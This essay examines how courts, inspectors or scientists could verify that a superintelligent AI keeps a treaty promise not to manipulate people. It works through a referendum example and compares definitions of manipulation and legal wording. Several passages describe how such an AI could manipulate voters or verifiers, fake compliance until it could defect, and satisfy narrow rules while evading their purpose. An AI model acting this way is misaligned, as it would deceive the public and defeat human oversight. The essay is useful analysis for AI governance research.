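# Verifying that humans remain free from subtle manipulation by a superintelligent AI

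## What an agreement not to manipulate people would ask a verifier to show

Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or degrading a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine and reject. A salesman who explains how a pension scheme works is persuading his customer, while one who hurries a frightened widow through the paperwork is manipulating her. Accounts of manipulation differ on the details, and much ordinary influence falls between these two examples.

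A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, including predicting and influencing people. No such system exists, though current AI systems can already change some people's minds in conversation. Suppose one did exist and had made an agreement with humanity, represented by whichever governments signed. Humanity gives the AI computing power and some authority over public affairs. In return, the AI provides services and accepts limits on its conduct, including a promise not to manipulate people (the non-manipulation term). A verifier, such as a court, an inspectorate or a panel of scientists, then has to gather and judge evidence on whether the AI is keeping that promise.

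People would want a term against manipulation because the rest of the agreement depends on it. Presumably they would keep the power to narrow the AI's authority, refuse a renewal or end the arrangement. But an AI that could shape what people want could get their consent to any amendment, including one that removed the other limits.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a broader risk, a state in which AI systems have replaced human labour in much of administration, security and justice. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Citizens still vote, but their votes have less and less effect on what the government does. At the extreme, the paper suggests, AI-driven culture might come to reliably override human judgment and values. This argument is about what could happen and has no measurements behind it, but it explains why good public services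 would not be enough to reassure anyone.

### Contracts between humans and AIs

Little has been written about how to verify a promise of this kind. The closest detailed proposal for dealings between humans and AIs is in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which examines what law could do about capable AIs whose goals differ from ours.

They start from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of nothing). So both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

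Salib and Goldstein reject a contract not to fight, because neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce its promises. If the AI broke the contract by destroying or disempowering humanity, no court would remain to hear the case, and perhaps nobody would remain to bring it. They would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that the two sides could make many small trades, such as computing power for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. They acknowledge that these numbers are schematic. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in their finished model, so each side still needs to know what the other intends. For this they point to nuclear agreements, which rely on repeated exchanges of information and on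 verification.

An agreement not to manipulate people looks more like the contract not to fight than like the vaccine bargain. A buyer who receives no vaccine knows it and can sue. An AI that manipulated people successfully could leave the courts and their judges in place, but nobody inclined to bring a claim. Salib and Goldstein were thinking of conquest when they wrote about captured institutions, but persuasion could capture an institution too.

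Some of the duties they would attach to AI rights are more directly useful. They suggest forbidding AIs to invest in political influence, which is closely related to the non-manipulation term. They also suggest requiring AIs to disclose information to regulators, log what they use computing power for, and share copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For similar reasons, they oppose broad privacy rights for AIs. This sort of access would give a verifier something to inspect. Manipulation would still be harder to trace than a campaign donation, which involves a payment, because a well-judged remark to a wavering voter leaves at most a line in a transcript.

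A larger problem is that Salib and Goldstein's model fails for a sufficiently powerful AI. An AI that could defeat humanity with negligible losses, and had nothing to gain from trade, would have no incentive to keep any bargain, and a superintelligent AI might well be in that position. The imagined agreement therefore depends on an assumption that their argument cannot supply, namely that the AI has some reason to keep its promises. It might still lose something by breaking them, or it might be disposed to keep them.

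Most other writing on deals with AIs concerns weaker systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about misaligned AIs that arrive too early to have a good chance of taking over. *Dealmaking AI*, a list of research questions, notes that deals typically require the AI to believe that humans could detect non-compliance, but leaves open what should count as compliance and how to arbitrate disputes. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of how companies could make their own statements believable to AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) is the closest in ambition, proposing a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give both humans and AIs rights and obligations. It argues in part that an AI kept obedient by the threat of deletion would simulate cooperation until it was strong enough to defect. That may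 be right, but an AI could also simulate compliance with a contract, so verification would still be needed.

### Why weapons and computers are easier to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. When the rules limit weapons or computers, there is usually something physical to detect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory study on-site inspection and remote sensing for treaties on AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes states fitting their data-centre chips with devices that let them show one another they are complying. Verification is unfinished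 even between states, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points to open technical problems in proving that an AI system has the properties its owner claims.

Missiles and chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them, seal them and return the next year to count them again. Manipulation can't be counted this way, and the AI would carry it out with the same words, pictures, timing and choices of what to mention that it uses for conduct the agreement allows. People would presumably want the AI to talk to them and advise them, so banning all influence would defeat much of the purpose of the agreement. An AI able to manipulate the public might also manipulate the verifiers, a risk that missile inspectors don't face from the missiles they inspect.

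This term is hard to check for two reasons. First, manipulated people may report that they are content, and if the manipulation worked, they sincerely hold the view it gave them. Second, most investigations of wrongdoing begin with a complaint, but the people with the most cause to complain may see no reason to.

The other difficulty is that a preference changed by manipulation looks like an ordinary change of mind. People also revise their opinions because they get older, hear a better argument or have a good experience with something they used to distrust, and they can end up with exactly the same opinion that manipulation would have produced. To see what the AI contributed, a verifier would need to know what people would have believed or wanted without its influence. Nobody observes this baseline directly, and if everyone has lived with the AI for years, there may be no comparable group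 of people from which to estimate it. Kulveit and colleagues met a version of this problem when they asked how to measure human disempowerment, because they could find no external reference point for many of the social systems they wanted to measure.

### The referendum case

Suppose the agreement puts the AI in charge of some public services and lets people widen its authority by referendum. In the first year, 40 per cent of people favour widening it. Ten years later, 70 per cent do, and a vote is approaching.

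One explanation is that the AI earned the support by governing well. Hospital queues shortened, the power stayed on, and people noticed. The other is that the AI gained the support by manipulation. It learned which people would yield to which kind of pressure, kept news of its failures from people who would have been put off by it, and won the public's support without the public ever weighing the case. Both explanations predict 70 per cent support, and both predict that supporters will mention the hospitals when asked why.

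Both explanations can also be partly true, in which case the AI has broken its promise. If good government accounts for 20 of the 30 points, support would have reached 60 per cent without manipulation and the proposal would still have passed. If it accounts for only 8, support would have reached 48 per cent and the proposal would have failed, so the manipulation changed the result.

A verifier faces three separate questions here.

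- Was there influence? Support may have risen for reasons that had little to do with anything the AI did, for instance because a generation grew up used to automated services.
- Was the influence manipulation? Publishing honest figures on hospital queues would influence voters and keep the term perfectly well. The answer for flattery or emotional appeals depends on which of several competing definitions the agreement adopts.
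- Did the AI do it? A political party, a company with a stake in the AI's expansion or another AI could have run the campaign.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence over their institutions without any deliberate act by an AI, if firms and governments simply followed their own incentives. Public opinion might drift in the same way, so the drafters would need to decide beforehand whether "manipulation" includes side effects or only effects the AI intended.

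Evidence on one question often leaves the others open. A careful comparison with the baseline might show that the AI raised support by 25 points without showing whether it did so by manipulation. A leaked plan for a deceptive campaign would be good evidence of manipulation and of authorship, even before anyone knew whether the campaign had changed any votes.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

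The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the other. Take the most natural thing for a verifier to do, which is to ask people whether they reached their views freely. Suppose that 95 per cent of manipulated people and 90 per cent of free people say that they did. (These figures are invented, like all the others below.) Suppose also that before asking, the verifier thinks a given person equally likely to be free or manipulated. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone who claims to be free really is:

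(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.486

A person's statement that they are free lowers the probability that they are from 50 per cent to about 48.6 per cent. In a group of 100 free people and 100 manipulated ones, 185 would say they are free, and 90 of those would be. Of the 15 who would say they are not, 10 would be free, so on these numbers a complaint would be mild evidence of freedom. This odd result is what one would expect if the manipulation were good at suppressing doubts.

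The direction of the shift matters less than its size. Swapping the two rates raises the probability to only 51.4 per cent. With a large enough survey, the verifier could easily tell a population in which 95 per cent claim to be free from one in which 90 per cent do, but this helps only if the verifier already knows which rate goes with manipulation. Learning that would require a group known to be manipulated and a group known to be free, and identifying such groups is what the verifier is trying to do.

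Other evidence could be far more informative. Suppose a verifier searches for records of the AI giving different voters contradictory accounts of the same policy, and such records would turn up in 40 per cent of cases where the AI was manipulating people and in 2 per cent of cases where it was not. Finding them would raise the probability of manipulation from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Finding none would lower it only to about 38 per cent, because the search would turn up no such records in 60 per cent of manipulation cases.

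Any method of checking will also produce false alarms, where the verifier finds manipulation that didn't happen, and missed violations, where it fails to find manipulation that did. If the AI produced 20 out of 1,000 shifts in public opinion by manipulation, a test that flags 90 per cent of the manipulated shifts and 5 per cent of the honest ones would flag 18 manipulated shifts and 49 honest ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, even though the test sounds accurate. A stricter test might flag only 1 per cent of the honest shifts, or about 10, but catch only half of the manipulated ones. About half of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss 10 violations, compared with 2 for the looser test.

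In the referendum case, a false alarm would overturn a decision people had made freely and punish the AI for running the hospitals well. It would also weaken the agreement, because an AI that expected penalties however it behaved would have little reason to comply. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point when they observe that threats cannot deter an AI that already expects humans to destroy it. A missed violation would give the AI wider authority and better means of influencing the next vote, and people might never get the chance to correct the error. The drafters could set different standards of proof for different responses, requiring less evidence to postpone the referendum by a year than to annul its result or penalise the AI.

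## Definitions of manipulation as possible treaty wording

Philosophers have proposed many definitions of manipulation, and none is generally accepted. Drafters could copy any of them into the non-manipulation term, but the verifier would have to look for something different under each one.

The following example, in which the AI never lies, shows how much the choice of definition matters. In the months before the referendum, a nurse uses the AI as a general adviser. It brings up the vote at the end of one of her night shifts. It tells her, truthfully, that hospital queues have halved and that the power has not failed for three years. It does not mention that it wrongly stopped benefits for 9,000 people last spring. It chose that hour because, according to its records, she asks fewer questions when she is tired. She fills in her postal vote before going to bed.

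Most people would probably think the AI had manipulated her, yet a fact-checker who read the transcript would find no error in it.

### Clauses about how the listener reasons

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, a 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as trickery, as pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason.

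A clause against bypassing reason would forbid the AI to change what people do without involving their deliberation. The clearest case is a subliminal message that makes viewers buy a drink without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly works far less well than its reputation suggests, though a superintelligent AI might find a method that works. The clause covers little else. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, and so has the nurse, however tired she was. Drafters could widen the clause to any influence other than reasons and evidence, but it would then cover frightening pictures of smokers' lungs and dressing up for a job interview.

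Some philosophers now ask whether the influence made the person's reasoning worse, rather than whether it bypassed that reasoning. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to their reasons for acting. This definition fits the nurse well, but to apply it, a verifier would need to know how she would have handled the same facts after a night's sleep. The verifier would also have to decide which reasons she should have responded to, and her own interests might conflict with her moral principles.

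Trickery accounts of manipulation start from characters like Iago, who ruins Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less important. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

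The definition covers the adviser because it includes the part about attention. Everything the nurse came to believe was true, but the AI kept her attention on queues and electricity and away from the benefits. Tiredness may also matter on its own. Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

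Nagging is the best counterexample to defining manipulation as trickery. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone until they give in has not tricked them. Noggle's 2025 version tries to include such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake, and by counting acting against one's better judgement as a mistake. It is not yet clear that all pressure works through such mistakes.

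Trickery accounts also differ over whether a mental state is faulty by the manipulator's own standard or by an objective one. If the standard is the manipulator's, the verifier has to find out what the AI considered relevant to the vote. If it is objective, the verifier has to decide which facts deserved the nurse's attention, which is sometimes easy. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein imagines a seller who truthfully tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will plainly need many in the next six months. Any surveyor could name the missing fact. But in a contested referendum, the two campaigns would disagree about which facts voters needed to hear.

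Anne Barnhill's definition adds the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that typically go against her self-interest or are likely to in that particular situation. This usefully excludes a friend who makes a nervous speaker a little overconfident before a talk. Manipulation for the target's own good is harder to classify. A man who uses guilt to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner still seems to be manipulating the friend, but the definition covers this only if we consider what guilt trips typically do rather than what this one did. An AI accused under this clause would reply that giving it wider authority was in the nurse's interest, and the verifier could not answer without taking a side in the referendum.

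The word "directly" also leaves a gap. Barnhill distinguishes directly influencing a person's attitudes from influencing the person by changing their options or situation. An AI that runs public services could do the latter by clearing hospital queues in the month before a vote and letting them grow again afterwards, without saying anything to anyone. To cover this, drafters would need a second clause about how the AI runs public services.

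*Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of Sunstein's 2025 book, describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This wording is usefully broad, covering much trickery and covert influence but excluding coercion, which is usually open. It fits one of his test cases, a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 of compulsory fees. But another test case is frightening pictures on cigarette packets, and two verifiers with identical evidence could disagree about whether these respect a smoker's capacity to choose. His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, depended on whether a statement sufficiently engaged that capacity. A verifier could at least try to measure engagement. Respect is harder to measure, but its absence is closer to what seems wrong with the AI's choice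 of hour.

### Clauses about pressure, concealment and indifference

Pressure is the easiest of these to see. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is not convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. She has made refusing awkward without coercing him. A verifier with transcripts could look for threats to withdraw help, displays of disappointment and repeated requests. But the pressure clause would not cover Iago, and most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Nor would the clause cover the adviser, unless the AI had raised the vote night after night until the nurse gave in.

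Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that it works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account explains why framing effects and misdirection seem objectionable, since people cannot scrutinise an influence they have not noticed. Guilt trips are the standard counterexample, because the victim usually knows what is happening. Some writers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who uses a guilt trip to get a phone does not hide that intention.

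This clause would cover the nurse's case because she did not know why the AI raised the vote when it did. But an AI could easily get around it. If the AI had told her that it was raising the vote then because tired people agree more readily, the influence would no longer have been hidden, but she might still have been too tired to care. A notice in the terms of service might be enough to comply on paper.

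Michael Klenk designed his account to cover manipulation that isn't hidden. *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the target a good reason to go along. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "careless" made readers think of someone lazy, while many manipulators plan carefully. His example is a person who shares fake news to show which group he belongs to and doesn't particularly want anyone to believe it. The account also fits software that tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. Its weak point may again be the interview candidate, whom it seems to count as a manipulator because she picks her suit for its effect on the panel and knows it reveals little about her work.

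The AI adviser would clearly breach Klenk's clause, because it chose the hour to win agreement at the expense of understanding. But the breach lies in how it chose the hour, and an honest adviser who happened to speak at the same hour could have produced the same transcript.

| What the clause forbids | Would the adviser breach it? | What the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation altogether | No, because the nurse did think about her vote | Evidence that she decided without weighing anything |
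| Making someone's reasoning worse (Renzo) | Yes, if tiredness impaired her judgement | A comparison of her judgement when tired and when rested |
| Inducing a faulty mental state (Noggle) | Probably | What the AI knew and left out, and a standard of relevance |
| Inducing a faulty state against the person's interests (Barnhill) | Depends on what her interests are | The same, plus a judgement about her interests |
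| Failing to respect reflective choice (Sunstein) | Probably | The whole exchange, and a panel to judge it |
| Pressure short of coercion | No, unless the AI kept returning to the subject | Transcripts |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, unless the AI disclosed its timing | How the AI chose the hour, and what she knew or could easily have found out |
| Indifference to the person's reasons (Klenk) | Yes | How the AI chose between possible messages and times |

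### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system might learn to manipulate people even though no designer intended it to. It covers language models and the recommender systems that choose people's videos and news. It describes possible definitions of manipulation along four axes and reviews ways of measuring each.

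An AI has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, which maps the AI's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the quantity the AI learns to increase. If a path runs from a decision through the nurse's opinions to the reward, the AI has an incentive to change her opinions. The AI may never act on that incentive, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could also manipulate by accident, with no incentive at all. In the referendum case, a verifier would learn very little from incentives. The agreement gives the AI more authority when public support rises, so an AI that wanted authority would have the same incentive whether or not it was keeping its promise.

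Intent, as they use the word, does not imply consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One definition they review, by Hal Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Checking foresight directly would mean reading the system's model of the world, which is rarely accessible in language models. A verifier could also change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If the nurse moved to day shifts and the AI's remarks about the vote moved from seven in the morning to late evening, the timing would probably not be a coincidence.

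Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Asking people directly may not measure it reliably, because a question such as "Did the AI wait until you were tired?" may lead them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system's operation instead. That measure would probably be useless for a superintelligent AI, since people would understand an honest one as poorly as a manipulative one.

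Richens and colleagues define an action as harming a person if, on balance, the person would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, a verifier would need a baseline for how the person would have fared without the action. Using the person's earlier self as the baseline would count any significant change in them as harm, including what they learned from the news. Some researchers instead try to estimate how people would have changed without the system, which is difficult even for a video feed.

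### Harm done by the process and harm done by the outcome

"Harm" in a treaty could also mean two things. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) separates outcome harm, which follows from what a person ends up doing, from process harm, which lies in how the persuader got them to do it. If an AI gave someone sound reasons to eat better and that person then developed an eating disorder, this would be an outcome harm with no process harm. On the paper's account, manipulation harms a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking even if the outcome is good.

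If the AI won wider authority and then governed superbly, a clause about outcomes would give the nurse no grounds for complaint, whatever the AI had done to get elected. A clause about process avoids this problem, and the verifier would not have to judge whether the public voted wisely. El-Sayed and colleagues also prefer to focus on process, partly because so many other causes affect outcomes.

They define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways *likely* to subvert or degrade someone's decision-making. The word "likely" is helpful because a verifier could test the adviser's approach on other tired people and would not have to prove what went on in the nurse's head. They list cherry-picking as a mechanism of persuasion, and the timing of a message as a factor in how susceptible people are. They rank cherry-picking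 in an intermediate group for risk of process harm, below deception, though they say the ordering is not an exact science. They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite real health benefits and shame the client about her body in the same conversation.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must show it empirically. If so, a clause that required proof of lost autonomy would restore much of the burden that the focus on process had removed.

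### Wording in existing law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a non-manipulation term already in force. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

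A regulator would need to establish all of that. For the nurse, it would have to show how she would have voted after a night's sleep, and then find significant harm in one postal vote. The Article mentions groups of people, so a regulator could add many such votes together, but it would still have to show that the result was harmful, which is hard if the hospitals are running well. The phrase "aim or effect" seems to remove the need to prove intent, but the word "purposefully" may partly restore it.

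The neighbouring Article 5(1)(b) deals with exploiting vulnerabilities. According to EPR, a European network of disability services, the vulnerabilities must come from age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, a list that does not include tiredness.

*Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen) describes the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these prohibitions as non-binding. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A regulator applying this distinction would be left arguing about whether a conversation made up of true statements was transparent.

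*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a draft of the Act for protecting only behaviour and argued that it should cover preferences too, because an AI could distort what someone wants now and change what they do only much later. The final Article still refers to behaviour. The objection is serious in the referendum case. The AI could spend nine years making people fonder of automated government, and until polling day no one would have made a decision that a regulator could examine.

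By Franklin and colleagues' own argument, a system that learns and acts on people's preferences also changes them, even when it serves people well. A ban on changing preferences would therefore forbid most useful advice. Franklin and colleagues would ban only purposeful and material manipulation or distortion of preferences, but a verifier could not apply "distortion" without some theory of which changes are acceptable. One of the four parts of their definition of an informed decision is that nobody manipulated the person, so a treaty that defined manipulation as damage to informed decisions would be circular.

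Human rights law covers thoughts as well as behaviour. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It allows states to limit how people express a religion or belief, but not what they think. The only interference it explicitly bans is coercion, which the adviser did not use. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in a report to the General Assembly that freedom of thought includes protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. Whether this covers the nurse's case depends on the meaning of "impermissible", which is not settled. The Council of Europe's 2019 declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes warns that personalised and subconscious persuasion may affect people's ability to form their own opinions. It calls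 for public debate about where permissible persuasion ends but, like Shaheed's report, gives a verifier no test to apply.

### Accurate wording and checkable wording

The clauses that best describe what the AI did to the nurse are the hardest to check. Klenk's clause depends on how the AI chose its words and timing, and Renzo's depends on how the nurse would have reasoned if she had been rested. A verifier could enforce a ban on threats and repeated requests using only transcripts, but that ban would not cover what the AI did to her.

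Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) suggests that domestic law should first prohibit the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that cost people money, because a general legal right against manipulation risks being both vague and too broad. Sunstein doubts that any single definition captures all of manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. If he is right, even perfect evidence would not settle whether some influences are manipulative.

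A list of banned practices works for hotels and subscription companies because they mostly reuse tricks that regulators have seen before, but a superintelligent AI could invent new ones. Similarly, Franklin and colleagues expect any list of the psychological traits that an AI might exploit to go out of date quickly.

Drafters could combine the two approaches, using a broad clause, perhaps Klenk's, to define the breach and narrower duties to produce evidence about it. The AI might have to record why it raised a political subject when it did, and give the main facts on the other side whenever it discussed the vote. Breaking one of these duties would itself be a violation and a reason to investigate further. Compliance would be much weaker evidence that the AI was not manipulating people. For example, a rule against discussing the referendum between ten at night and eight in the morning would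 be easy to enforce, but the AI could obey it and still seek out tired people at noon.

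## Telling acceptable changes of preference from induced ones

A rule that the AI must leave people's preferences unchanged would forbid most useful advice, and it would rest on a mistaken view of how people come to want things. Schools change what children want, friends pick up each other's tastes, and a good argument can change a voter's mind. These preference changes are all induced, meaning that an outside party caused them, and people are glad of many of them. Preferences also change without outside influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that they shift with age, hunger and even the act of choosing, since people tend to value an option more once they have picked it.

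An AI that had to keep public support for its authority at 40 per cent for ten years could probably do so only by interfering with people's opinions. For example, it might have to hide the fact that hospital queues had shortened, or play down its record to people who were impressed by it. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Existing systems already raise this problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. The size of such a shift doesn't show whether the chatbot educated people or corrupted them.

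### Endorsement and personal history

Harry Frankfurt's answer, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), was to look at people's second-order desires, meaning what they want to want. One addict hates craving a drug, while another is happy to crave it. On Frankfurt's view, only the second identifies with the craving. By this test, a voter's support for the AI would be her own if she approved of supporting it.

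Asking whether a person approves of her new desire may not reveal manipulation, because an AI able to change what she wants might also change what she approves of wanting. Frankfurt held that once a person identifies with a desire, how she came to do so does not affect her responsibility. He may have been right about responsibility, but a verifier who followed him would miss any manipulation that also secured the person's approval. Gerald Dworkin, who also based autonomy on higher-order reflection, added the condition that nothing, such as hypnosis or manipulation, has subverted the reflection itself. This condition correctly excludes manipulated approval, but it makes the test circular, since a verifier would need to know whether the person had been manipulated in order to apply it.

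John Christman looked instead at how a person acquired her desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) he counted a desire as autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. The nurse whom the AI approached after a night shift might well have resisted if she had known why it chose that hour. But a boy who fights his piano lessons for years may grow up loving music, and that love still seems to be his own even though he resisted. Christman later asked whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its true history in a range of conditions. A verifier could try this by telling supporters exactly how the AI had won them over and checking whether they felt alienated from their support. The test could miss a sufficiently thorough manipulation,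 which might leave nobody feeling alienated.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) illustrates why it might matter how a person acquired their values. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who formed her values over many years. Beth is equally gifted but more easy-going, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now wants what Ann wants and endorses it just as firmly, so no test of their present attitudes could distinguish them. Mele concluded that Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

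Everyone gets their first values from people they did not choose, so a test that rules out what was done to Beth might seem to rule out every upbringing. The natural reply is that a decent upbringing builds the capacities that Beth's brainwashers bypassed. But this reply doesn't cover children who grow up during a long agreement. A voter who is eighteen in the tenth year was eight when the AI arrived, and the AI could have shaped her values before she had much capacity to bypass.

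### Adaptation and transformation

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. An AI could win support this way without praising itself. For example, if it let every human-run hospital deteriorate, people might stop wanting human-run hospitals.

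Elster also suggested how to tell adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back, while a preference based on experience does not. A verifier could reopen some human-run clinics and see whether patients returned. Their return would be some evidence of adaptation. If they stayed with the AI, they might have learned that it was better, or the AI might have changed them in a lasting way.

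Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences against critics, arguing that it is often rational to fit one's wants to one's circumstances. For example, a runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess is not obviously irrational. Bruckner would judge such preferences by the person's own appraisal of them, but this again relies on endorsement, which someone else may have shaped.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different doubt, about how much authority the earlier self's judgement should have. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change both what people know and what they value, so people cannot properly assess these experiences beforehand. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a Cardiff University blog post, asks whether people facing such choices should go by the values they hold when they choose or the values they will hold when the effects arrive. Ten years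 of government by an AI might be such an experience, in which case the 40 per cent figure would record the opinions of people who did not yet know what they were judging.

A cult could say the same about its recruits. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a partial reply. People need not go through deep changes blindly, because they can glimpse the value of something and work towards appreciating it. Ammann develops the idea with an example of two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members.

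For Ammann, the difference is how much each of them directed the process and could have slowed or stopped it. In a third case, which Ammann places somewhere between the other two, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system kept serving videos about it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues more generally that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

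Requiring that people be able to stop a change partway is not always good. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if they cannot turn back, and some worthwhile changes may be similar. Ammann accepts that the standard will rule out some good changes but thinks that abandoning it would risk much worse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sets out similar conditions, including meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the power to refuse, leave or revise one's aims. A verifier could check some of these without knowing what anyone thinks, for example by testing whether a town can stop using the AI's services and how long that takes. But an AI could pass such checks by leaving people free to stop while making sure that nobody wanted to.

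### Preferences about how preferences change

Another approach is to ask people which changes they would welcome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, which can concern which preferences to have or how preferences may form. For example, a man might want to enjoy exercise but refuse to be hypnotised into enjoying it.

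*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes of preference from unwelcome ones, because the system causes both. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would presumably welcome a recommender system that changed his taste. Ashton and Franklin propose that the system predict how a recommendation would affect a person's preferences and ask permission before making it, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance.

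They admit that a system could get round this by changing the meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. This offers little reassurance about a superintelligent AI, so it would be safer to record people's meta-preferences before the AI had any contact with them.

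Even an accurate record would need interpretation. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also doubt that calm, fully informed reflection is a neutral standard, because some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

### When the AI can change the judge

Most methods for training an AI to serve people assume that each person has one fixed set of preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

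- S is the set of situations the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that situation s and cognitive state θ become s′ and θ′ after the AI takes action a.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward, or score, that a person in state θ gives to the AI taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′.

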